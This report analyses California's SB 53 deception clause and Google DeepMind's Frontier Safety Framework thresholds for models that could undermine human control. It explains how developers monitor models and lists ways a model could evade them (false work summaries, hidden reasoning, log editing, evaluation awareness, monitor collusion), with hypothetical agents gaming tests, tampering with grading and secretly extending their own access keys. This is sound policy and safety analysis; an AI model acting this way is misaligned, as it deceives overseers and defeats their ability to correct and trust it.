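# When a frontier model deceives its developer's monitoring: California's SB 53 and Google DeepMind's Gemini

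## Background: how developers watch their models, and how a model could deceive them

If Gemini misled Google about what it was doing, how would Google know, and whom would it have to tell? Gemini is the family of general-purpose AI models that Google builds through its laboratory Google DeepMind. It answers questions in a chat window, writes software, runs commands and works through long tasks with little supervision, some of them inside Google. A company that gives a model such work needs a way to check what the model did, including whether the model's own account of it is accurate.

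SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's published protocol for recognizing and limiting severe risks from its models.

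SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is a model that, under certain conditions, deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This report calls this the deception clause. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file incident reports confidentially.

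### How a reasoning model learns and acts

A developer first trains a model like Gemini on a vast body of writing, adjusting its weights (billions of numerical parameters) until it predicts the next word well. The developer then trains it by reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The grader can be a person, but is more often a program that runs tests on code the model wrote, or a second AI model with a marking scheme.

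A grader never measures exactly what the developer wants. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming problem and ten pass the tests, six because the code is right and four because it exploits a gap in the tests. All ten earn the same reward, so training reinforces exploiting the gap as well as writing correct code. In general, training raises the average of a score R, while the developer cares about a quality V that nobody can compute directly. Every attempt with a high R and a low V trains the model toward behavior the developer doesn't want.

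A reasoning model writes out plans, calculations, doubts and corrections in ordinary language before it answers. Developers call this text its chain of thought. Much of the training rewards only the final result, so the model can reach that result in many different ways.

The same model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it use tools. The model writes a request, such as a command to open a file or run a program. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's working text. The model then reasons about the result and writes its next request. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds. Each request passes through software that the developer can inspect and change, so that software is the natural place to limit and monitor what the model does.

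### Controls and monitoring

Controls limit what a model can do, regardless of its goals. Permissions determine which files, accounts and tools an agent can use. A sandbox is an isolated environment designed to prevent programs running in it from accessing the company's real systems or the open internet. Shutdown is the ability to stop a run, cancel its credentials or withdraw the model from use.

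Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) take this line of defense from computer security in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, like a bank clerk who holds keys but might be stealing. They say AI systems will probably do more specialized jobs than human staff, so a developer can restrict their permissions more finely. The mix of defenses changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* starts with sandboxes during research, adds alignment tests and close monitoring once employees use the model, and ends with protections that work at the scale of public release.

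Developers use monitoring to learn what a model did within those limits. The simplest form is a log, which records each request and its result. Logs are good evidence of what happened if the agent could not act without being logged and could not edit the log. Developers also use classifiers, programs that score text or actions for signs of trouble, to sort through more material than any staff could read in full.

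A model's chain of thought can show why it took an action. If a log shows that an agent opened a file of tests, which an honest programmer also does, the chain of thought may show that it did so to copy the answers. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers used one language model to read another's reasoning and caught the second model subverting coding tests and deceiving users. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But developers can easily make this method less reliable. When OpenAI penalized the incriminating thoughts during training, the model hid its intent and most of the misbehavior continued. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring a model during training but being wary of using the monitor as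 a training signal.

The volume of traffic creates another difficulty. Suppose agents run five million sessions in a month and five of them involve real deception. A classifier that catches four of the five, and wrongly flags only one honest session in a thousand, will produce about 5,000 alerts, of which four are real deception. This is why monitoring is done in tiers. Shah and colleagues propose that a system needing little computing power check everything and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable systems that need more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a working tiered system. Its lowest layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its words. The next layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

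A model could deceive its developer at any of these points. It could write a false summary of its work, or split the work into steps that each look harmless. It could keep its reasons out of the chain of thought or disguise them. With enough access, it could alter the log. It could also recognize that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well until the test is over. Where the monitors are themselves AI models, Shah and colleagues add the possibility of collusion, in which a misaligned monitor deliberately does not report what it detects.

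### Mistakes, grader gaming, deception and scheming

Many false reports from a model involve no deception. For example, a Google engineer might ask Gemini to repair a function that counts the days between two dates but gives wrong answers in leap years. An hour later, all twenty automated tests of the repair pass, and the agent has written a two-line summary of what it did.

Perhaps the agent got it wrong. Its code treats every fourth year as a leap year, which fails for 2100, and none of the tests covers 2100. In its summary, the agent states in good faith that the function now works. This is a mistake as Shah and colleagues define it, because the system did not know that its output would lead to harm the developer did not intend.

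Or the agent may have failed to find the bug, opened the test file and written code that returns the twenty expected answers but is useless for any other date. This is gaming the grader, more formally called specification gaming. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in cybersecurity tasks, explains the term as satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its intended outcome. "Reward hacking" is a near synonym, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves it for cases where a model learns to exploit flaws during training. That paper studies how finished models behave in use. In one of its settings, a model meets a sales quota by logging an invalid sale.

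A model can know that it is gaming a task. *Every Model Cheats* cites work by METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, in which models showed they knew their behavior was not what users intended. But a model can game a task without lying about it. If the summary reads "could not find the bug, so the code returns the expected test answers", the engineer has received an accurate report, even though the function is bad.

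The agent deceives her when it writes instead that it has corrected the leap-year arithmetic, or adds a comment claiming that the table of answers is there to save computing time. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how gaming a metric can lead to deception. Exploiting a flawed metric does not deceive people directly, but the high score later misleads developers and users who take it as a sign of competence. That is a loose use of "deception", since a score can mislead people even if the model never tried to make anyone believe anything. A false statement or a concealed step is a better sign of deception for an investigator, because it leaves evidence that can be found.

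The deception clause covers only deception against the developer, and the engineer here works for Gemini's developer. If a programmer at another company had received the same summary, the model would have deceived a user, which the clause does not cover.

An agent could also leave the function alone and edit the test file so that every test passes, which is harder to classify as either gaming or deception. *AI Deception* calls this reward tampering, because the model changes how its work is graded instead of exploiting an existing flaw in the grading, and classes it as a form of deception. But an agent that reports the edit has hidden nothing, however badly it has damaged the engineer's ability to check its work.

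In the last version, the agent fixes the arithmetic and the function works perfectly. In the same batch of changes, the agent extends the life of its own access key and labels this routine clean-up. It does so because it has a goal that outlasts the task, which is to keep its access to Google's code. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) defines scheming as knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective misaligned with the developer's intentions. The agent that lied about the table of answers was covering up poor work, whereas a scheming agent may do excellent work nearly all the time, because good work keeps people from looking closely.

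All twenty tests pass in every version, so the engineer cannot tell from the tests alone which version she has. Google DeepMind's terms do not distinguish the versions either. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" for any case in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, including cases where the system does not try to hide the harm. Their use of "knowingly" also covers an "instinctive" bias left by training. A system can therefore be misaligned in their sense without deceiving anyone.

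### Capability, propensity and event

The evidence that a model can deceive its developer (its capability) differs from the evidence that it tends to (its propensity), and both differ from the evidence that it did so in a particular system on a particular day.

Testers measure capability by getting a model to try its best. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model that cannot pass their tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use, whatever its inclinations. Passing shows only that the model has some of the necessary skill.

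To measure a model's propensity to cheat, testers put it in a situation where cheating would give it an advantage, don't tell it to cheat, and count how often it does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* does this in eight settings, three of them coding tasks. Some developers also run honeypot tests, which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved. Evaluation awareness makes all these counts less reliable, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore treats fixed tests as only one kind of evidence, alongside monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for misbehavior.

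A tendency to deceive that is too small for any practical test to detect can still lead to deception in ordinary use. If a model deceives its developer in one session in a million, a test of 10,000 sessions has about a 99% chance of finding no deception. Five million sessions of ordinary use would include about five deceptions, the same number as in the monitoring example above.

Safety frameworks mostly measure capability. Google built its framework primarily around capability thresholds, including one at which it can no longer rule out a model significantly undermining human control. Google considers propensities and the record of past incidents later, when it judges whether its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is divided in a similar way. It separates the threshold assessments from an alignment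 assessment, which covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach, and it covers monitoring of the model under another heading, AI control.

Google's duty to report under SB 53 depends on whether an incident has occurred. A test showing that Gemini could deceive Google would not by itself require a report to Cal OES, and a reassuring test result would not excuse Google from reporting a deception that met the clause's conditions. To find out whether it must report, Google has to look at what Gemini did in actual use, both by the public and by its own employees. The law requires Cal OES's reporting mechanism to record whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of its model.

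## What SB 53 counts as a model deceiving its developer

SB 53's definitions are in section 22757.11 of the California Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces. A "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
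- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in the circumstances that the deception clause describes.

Stolen weights, catastrophes and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only after actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider that an exceptionally high bar for a basic, low-burden reporting duty. If a thief copied Gemini's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would not qualify. Neither would an escape in which a Gemini agent destroyed $20 million of data but injured nobody. The deception clause requires no harm, so it is the only part of the definition that can give the state early warning. Arnold and Llerena add that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents identically, so a reading that prevails in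 California will probably matter in those states too.

The deception clause does depend on the idea of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

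- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. The definition covers a developer's own development, storage and use of a model as well as its release, so a Gemini model that only Google's staff can access can pose a catastrophic risk.

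The deception clause applies only when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer with the aim of subverting controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test for that behavior and involve materially increased catastrophic risk.

### A frontier model

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier model must also be a foundation model, as Gemini clearly is, with broad training data, general-purpose output and the ability to adapt to many different tasks.

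The computing threshold is harder to check from outside. By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model using 500 billion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens. There seems to be no public figure for Gemini's training compute. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, lists Gemini 2.0 as a frontier model, but it uses "frontier" to mean only "most advanced" and gives no compute figure.

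Even so, Google's largest current models very likely exceed the threshold. A finding in the July 2025 draft placed the frontier of that time at 10^26 operations, and developers have kept scaling up since. It is less clear whether smaller Gemini models exceed it. The definition leaves open whether a larger model's computing counts toward the total for a smaller model trained on its outputs, a method called distillation. The answer affects whether Google must report, since SB 53 only encourages reports about models below the threshold.

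### Deceptive techniques against the developer

SB 53 does not define "deceptive", and the word has at least two plausible readings. Under one, a model deceives only if it has something like an intention to mislead. Under the other, a model deceives even without such an intention if its conduct leads the developer to believe something false and that belief helps the model get past a control.

The wording gives some support to both readings. The model must use deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which normally implies a purpose. But the statute defines an AI model as a system that can act for "explicit or implicit objectives", so the purpose could be a tendency left by training rather than a deliberate plan. For crimes such as theft, the definition of catastrophic risk also covers conduct that would be a crime if a human had done it, but the drafters did not use that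 comparison for deception.

Arnold and Llerena apply the clause to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They call deception notoriously hard to define, and say the agents may have deceived OpenAI or may simply have used every available means to solve their task. The facts public at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

The conduct reading looks easier to apply, because investigators can find false statements and concealed steps in a log. It also gives a sensible answer for the leap-year repair described earlier. An agent that mistakenly believes its code works has given the engineer a false picture, but it hasn't used that picture to get past oversight, as it would if it extended its own access key and labeled the change routine clean-up. The two readings differ most on habits. A model that training has rewarded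 for claiming to have run security checks it skipped may make the claim every time without anything resembling a plan. That would be deception under the conduct reading, but Google could reasonably argue that it isn't under the intent reading.

The deception must also be "against the frontier developer", so deceiving a customer doesn't count, even if Gemini defeats the customer's own monitoring system. A false explanation aimed at one of Google's automated monitors presumably qualifies, since Google relies on the monitor to learn what happened. Deceiving another Alphabet company is a borderline case, because the statute's definitions include affiliates in a developer's revenue, but the deception clause refers only to the developer.

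### Subverting controls or monitoring

"Controls" and "monitoring" have no statutory definitions either. In their ordinary technical sense, they cover the safeguards described earlier, from sandboxes to chain-of-thought monitoring.

Ordinary work reports are harder to classify. An engineer who reads an agent's summary of its repair is, in a loose sense, monitoring the agent. If every status report to an employee counts as monitoring, this condition excludes very little, because most lies to a developer's staff concern the model's own work. A narrower reading would limit "monitoring" to systems and procedures that the developer set up to detect misconduct or loss of control. This reading fits better with the adjacent word "controls", but the text doesn't require it.

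A similar question is whether a model subverts a control when it misleads a grader during training. Arguably it does, because the grader's scores shape how the model will behave as well as measuring its performance. Google faces this question in practice because Gemini 4 Argon tried to interfere with its grading.

The deception doesn't seem to have to succeed to count. The clause covers a model that uses deception "to subvert" oversight, which describes an aim. Other definitions in the same list explicitly require a result. Stolen weights count only if the theft "results in" death or injury, and loss of control counts only if it is "causing" death or injury. The drafters could likewise have required that the model actually subvert its developer's monitoring. Google could argue that a technique that never fooled anyone did not subvert anything, but the neighboring definitions make that the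 weaker argument.

### Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior

The clause exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exemption, a developer that tested its models for deception would have to report an incident whenever a test elicited it, which would give the developer a reason to run fewer tests. The exemption plainly covers a honeypot test, and it would also cover a stealth test in which researchers tell Gemini to get around oversight unnoticed.

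"This behavior" most naturally means the use of deception to subvert controls or monitoring, so a test for some other skill falls outside the exemption. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the OpenAI incident, which began in a test of offensive hacking skills, arguably falls outside the exemption too, because the test was meant to elicit hacking in a controlled environment and, to their knowledge, its designers had not contemplated an attack on a real company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the law more loosely, saying that the reporting duty covers certain incidents that happen outside of an evaluation. Under that reading, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would have no effect, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect.

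A training run isn't an evaluation in the usual sense, because it changes the model rather than just measuring it. Google might argue that each graded attempt in reinforcement learning is a small evaluation. Even then, most training tasks exist to teach coding, mathematics or tool use, so they are not "designed to elicit" deception. The exception would be a training environment that Google had built to tempt the model into deceiving its overseers, for example to penalize it when it did. It is an open question whether such an environment counts as an evaluation.

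SB 53 probably applies to training as well as deployment. Its definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers development, and incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. AGORA's copy of the law includes a legislative finding that incident reporting enables "monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI, but a general finding would probably not outweigh those specific provisions.

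The exemption also depends on what the developer designed, regardless of what the model believed. If Gemini disabled logging on a real Google system because it thought it was in a test, the exemption would not apply. It is less clear whether the exemption covers conduct that extends beyond a genuine test. For example, a model might pass a stealth test as instructed and then alter the real record of its results. Google designed the test to elicit stealth, but altering the record is arguably outside the context of the test.

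### Materially increased catastrophic risk

The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this was the hardest condition to satisfy in the OpenAI case. They write that hacking skill raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. The incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries, so it seemed to them far from the mass harm described in the statute.

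Whether an incident counts depends largely on what "demonstrates" means. The incident might have to increase the risk itself, as when a model disables a monitor and goes on working unobserved, or it might only have to reveal that the risk was already higher than anyone thought. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language summary of the signed law, suggests the first reading, because it describes the category as deceptive behavior that increases catastrophic risks. The word "demonstrates" fits the second reading better, and on that reading even a failed attempt can qualify.

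Some invented numbers show how. Before an incident, Google puts the chance that one of its models has a lasting aim of escaping oversight at 1 in 1,000. It estimates that a model with that aim would have a 1 in 50 chance of contributing to a catastrophe over the following year. Ignoring every other source of danger, the risk is

1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 50,000.

Google then catches the model secretly trying to copy its credentials to an outside server. If a model with the aim is 100 times as likely to try this as one without it, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the model has the aim rises from 0.1% to about 9%. The risk of catastrophe rises to about 1 in 550, roughly 90 times what it was, even though the attempt failed.

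A trivial lie raises the risk much less. For example, models without any lasting aim also sometimes claim to have run tests they skipped. If a model with such an aim is only 1.5 times as likely to make that false claim as one without it, the risk rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 33,000.

SB 53 doesn't settle even the credentials example, because it sets no percentage and names no baseline. A ninetyfold increase sounds material, but a 1 in 550 chance might not. The increase could be measured against the developer's earlier assessment, other models, or the risks society already accepts from older technology. The developer's last assessment seems the most practical baseline, since large developers have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release new frontier models.

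SB 53 includes evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. A model that deceives Google to escape its monitoring has already gone some way down that route, so this part of the definition may be easy to show. The definition also requires a foreseeable and material chance that one such evasion would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That chance depends largely on what the model can do and which systems it can reach. The same deceptive log entry might be almost no evidence of such a risk if it came from a weak model in a sealed sandbox, but considerable evidence if it came from a model skilled at hacking with write access to Google's production systems. The damage need not be physical, because SB 53 counts intangible property as well as tangible.

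### How the clause became narrower in 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In a July 9, 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned it into a transparency bill. The amendments drew on a report from experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's broader 2024 AI safety bill. The experts warned that sufficiently capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", including ways to get around oversight.

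The July 8 version of the deception clause already had most of its final wording. It covered a model's use of deceptive techniques against a large developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and set no further conditions on that conduct. It applied to any foundation model from a large developer, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

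The committee's analysis for the July 16 hearing set out amendments that Wiener had accepted. They did not change the deception clause, but they lowered the catastrophic risk threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. They also added a fifth kind of incident, in which a model reaches one of its developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. If this addition had become law, Google would have had to report the first time Gemini reached one of Google's thresholds, even if the model had never deceived anyone.

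The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that companies could face investigation over what a model might enable instead of what it had demonstrably done. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's definitions, including that of critical safety incidents, were vague and contradictory, and asked the legislature to remove "vague triggers".

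Wiener amended the bill again on September 5. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, issued for a September 11 hearing, describes the changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

| Event | Bill of July 8, 2025 | Bill of September 5, 2025, and final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights | Reportable without any harm | Only with death or bodily injury |
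| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or financial damage | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception of the developer | No catastrophic risk condition | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| First crossing of a danger threshold | Absent; the July committee amendments added it | Absent |

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk narrowed the deception clause most, and the switch from foundation models to frontier models narrowed it further. The September amendments also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July text treated evading a developer's control as a "dangerous capability", something a model was able to do, while the September text required the harm to arise from an incident in which the model was actually doing it. The July text covered assisting in a cyberattack, but under the September text a cyberattack counted only if it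 lacked meaningful human oversight. The drafters also replaced "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" with a single incident, which makes it harder to add up many small deceptions.

The September analysis lists the decision to limit certain incidents to those that cause actual harm. It quotes the new deception wording but does not explain what "demonstrates" or "materially increased" means, so it would give a court little help in determining the legislature's intent. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. That explains the direction of the changes better than the choice of words. Newsom signed the bill on September 29 with the clause unchanged.

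### Too narrow or too broad?

Critics of the final wording argue that it leaves developers almost nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must settle several disputed questions of fact before it has a duty to report. Often nobody can tell whether an event was deceptive, or whether it signals greater danger, without the kind of information a report should provide. Under their proposal, deception could still trigger a report but would not be required for one. The duty would depend on whether an event was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or exposed a security failure.

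Events in 2026 give this criticism some weight. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In reply, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The legislature's findings likewise refer to serious risks and threats to the public. Defenders of the clause can add that, under the evidential reading of "demonstrates", it covers a failed attempt by a dangerous model, which is more than "almost nothing". They can also note that large developers must separately send Cal OES summaries of their assessments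 of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a summary every few months is a poor substitute for prompt notice of a specific deception, especially if the developer's assessment missed it.

The opposite worry is that, without the catastrophic risk condition, developers would have to report every lie a model told. The industry letters that the committee printed do not make this exact argument, but their complaint about vague triggers comes closest. If agents ran five million sessions a month inside a company and one session in 10,000 contained a false account of the agent's own work, the company could have to file 500 reports a month, most of them about skipped tests and overstated results. Cal OES would have to review them all, because the law requires it to review every report a developer submits.

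But the July wording already excluded lies to users, lies in deception tests, and lies unrelated to controls or monitoring. It could have produced 500 reports or five, depending on whether an ordinary work summary counts as monitoring. A narrow definition of monitoring would have excluded most of the trivial cases and still covered the agent that disguised the extension of its access key. Under the enacted law, Google would also have to show how that extension made a catastrophe materially more likely, and it probably could not do so for a key to a minor code repository.

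Arnold and Llerena suggest another way to handle the volume: laws could let companies combine and anonymize reports, many incidents could wait for a periodic report, and only the most severe would need a rapid response. This considerably weakens the case for the catastrophic risk condition. Having many trivial reports is a good reason not to require a separate urgent filing for each one, but a quarterly count would take little work, and the state could use it to see whether deception was becoming more common.

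### Who decides what the clause means

No regulation, official guidance or court ruling appears to have interpreted the clause so far. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the law but doesn't explain how to apply the conditions. Snow's statement about OpenAI is the nearest thing to an official application, but Mission Local's account of it doesn't mention which condition he thought was missing.

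SB 53 also gives no agency an obvious way to fill the gap. Cal OES may adopt regulations that designate federal reporting rules as an adequate substitute for California's, but that is a different task from defining deception. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites comments on those three definitions, but not on the definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena want the legislature to grant a narrow power to refine the reporting rules, because the most informative events will change as the technology does.

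A court may have to consider some of these questions. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute instead of SB 53. The unfair competition law can reach conduct that another statute makes unlawful, so this choice doesn't rule out an argument about SB 53. But the case could also end without the court addressing the deception clause. Until a court or the legislature settles the clause's meaning, a developer that finds possible deception in its own logs must first decide for itself whether the clause applies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

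## Google DeepMind's thresholds for models that could undermine human control

Besides its duties under SB 53, Google has published its own standard for models that could escape oversight. The standard measures what a model can do, and Google has rewritten it twice since February 2025.

The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google sets each one by identifying the main ways a model could foreseeably lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A model that reaches a CCL may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. In April 2026, Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. The threshold for undermining human control began as a CCL and is now a TCL.

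### Three versions of the threshold

The first edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for autonomy. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) dropped it, on the grounds that a new section on "deceptive alignment" covered most of the same advanced risk. Google used this term for the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control, and gave no opinion on how likely that was.

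The new section set two CCLs for instrumental reasoning, or working out what steps would serve a goal. For example, an agent trying to keep its access key might reason that it must stop the security team from noticing. A model reached level 1 when such reasoning gave it enough situational awareness and stealth that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google defined situational awareness as the "ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting", and stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms".

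A model reached level 2 if Google could not detect or rule out the risk of it significantly undermining human control, even assuming that Google was monitoring its relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

For level 1, Google proposed an automated monitor that would read the model's chain of thought in high-stakes deployments, and said it believed this was effective. For level 2, it listed only future research. Google expected to justify deployments with a safety case, an argument that reviewers can assess, showing that the risk is low enough. It could argue either that the model was below level 1, and therefore incapable of substantially undermining control, or that monitoring would catch the model's malicious behavior. Google would have to support the monitoring argument with a control evaluation, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. If neither argument held, the model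 was at level 2. *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, a post about two pieces of this research, describes the same sequence of testing whether models can scheme and developing monitoring for when they can.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) retitled the section as "Misalignment (Exploratory Approach)". Google kept both definitions almost word for word but committed to less. It called the section illustrative, left misalignment off its list of identified risk domains and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Chain-of-thought monitoring became "one possible mitigation", which Google "may" apply in high-stakes internal deployments.

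*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the September edition as an expansion to address future scenarios in which misaligned models interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The new protocols focused on models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because such models might act without direction and companies would probably build them into their own AI development. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reported resistance to shutdown as one of the document's new threats. But Google had already published thresholds for models that could undermine human control in February, and the September edition made them less binding.

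Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on April 17, replaced both levels with a single Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. This TCL has the same definition as level 1, except that "discover" replaces "work out". It belongs to a domain that combines misalignment with machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of building better AI models.

Google therefore moved the same abilities from the severe tier to the significant one, but attached firmer consequences to them. Under version 3.0, reaching level 1 did not require any particular safeguard or approval. Reaching the TCL now starts a process of assessment and approval.

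In an April 2026 addition to their post, Flynn and colleagues explain that tracked capability levels (TCLs) help Google spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. They don't say why these particular abilities now belong to the lower tier. The framework's structure suggests a reason, since Google treats the TCL as the point where misalignment risks may begin and expects them to reach severe scale at the higher capability levels marked by its ML R&D thresholds.

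Version 3.1 still appears to be current. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists it as the latest, and *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) found no newer edition in late September. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon also uses both CCLs and TCLs.

### What "cannot rule out" asks an assessor to show

Under the definition, Gemini crosses the threshold unless an assessor can show that it couldn't undermine human control. A missing or badly designed test therefore counts toward crossing, because it doesn't rule out that ability.

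To place Gemini below the threshold, the assessor needs a list of realistic ways a model could undermine human control, such as disabling a monitor or slipping harmful code past a reviewer. The assessor then has to show that Gemini lacks at least one ability required for each method, and that the tests drew out Gemini's best performance. Google DeepMind tries to draw out that performance by giving models suitable supporting software and extra computing power during evaluations.

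The words "absent additional mitigations" mean she must imagine Gemini without extra safeguards, though presumably with the "basic oversight mechanisms" in the definition of stealth. Google doesn't say which mechanisms count as basic. If they are only logs and spot checks, a model that can evade those may cross the threshold. If they include chain-of-thought monitoring, the model must evade that too, which is close to the old level 2. As Google makes more kinds of monitoring routine, a model could drop back below the threshold without becoming less capable.

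Repeated testing can limit the uncertainty but not remove it. If Gemini fails a sabotage task in all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate, p, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n.

A model that fails all 300 trials could still have a success rate of about 1%. At that rate, it would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 unnoticed attempts. If staff shut it down after its first failure, its chance would stay at about 1%. Google doesn't say how confident an assessor must be or how many attempts to assume.

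"Significantly undermining" has no definition either. *All Governances Papers*, from the AI safety research organization Apollo Research, notes that the term "loss of control" appears in SB 53 and some companies' safety policies, but that policymakers lack a shared, usable understanding of it. Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes three grades of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to meet the economic threshold US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

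Google's TCL must cover events well short of strict loss of control, since it concerns harm that isn't severe. It is less clear whether the TCL covers a deviation, such as an agent that keeps a forbidden access key for a week and never uses it. Apollo's scale doesn't fully answer this, because it grades events largely by their damage, and a model could undermine its developer's control for months before it did any.

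### What became of level 2

Version 3.1 has no level 2, and its change log doesn't mention the removal. In the 2025 editions, level 2 was the threshold for Gemini learning to plan in ways that its chain of thought didn't reveal. Google's main proposed safeguard would stop working at that point. The nearest equivalent in version 3.1 is the chance that something circumvents, deactivates or subverts the safeguards, which is listed among the things a risk assessment could consider.

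There are reasonable arguments for removing level 2. Google never attached a safeguard to it, so if a model had reached it, staff would have known they had a problem but not what to do. Whether a model was at level 2 also depended on the monitor. For example, a model could be placed at level 2 when a monitor catches 60% of its sabotage attempts, then return to level 1 when an improved monitor catches 99.9%. Assessing the model against Google's current defenses handles such changes better than a fixed label.

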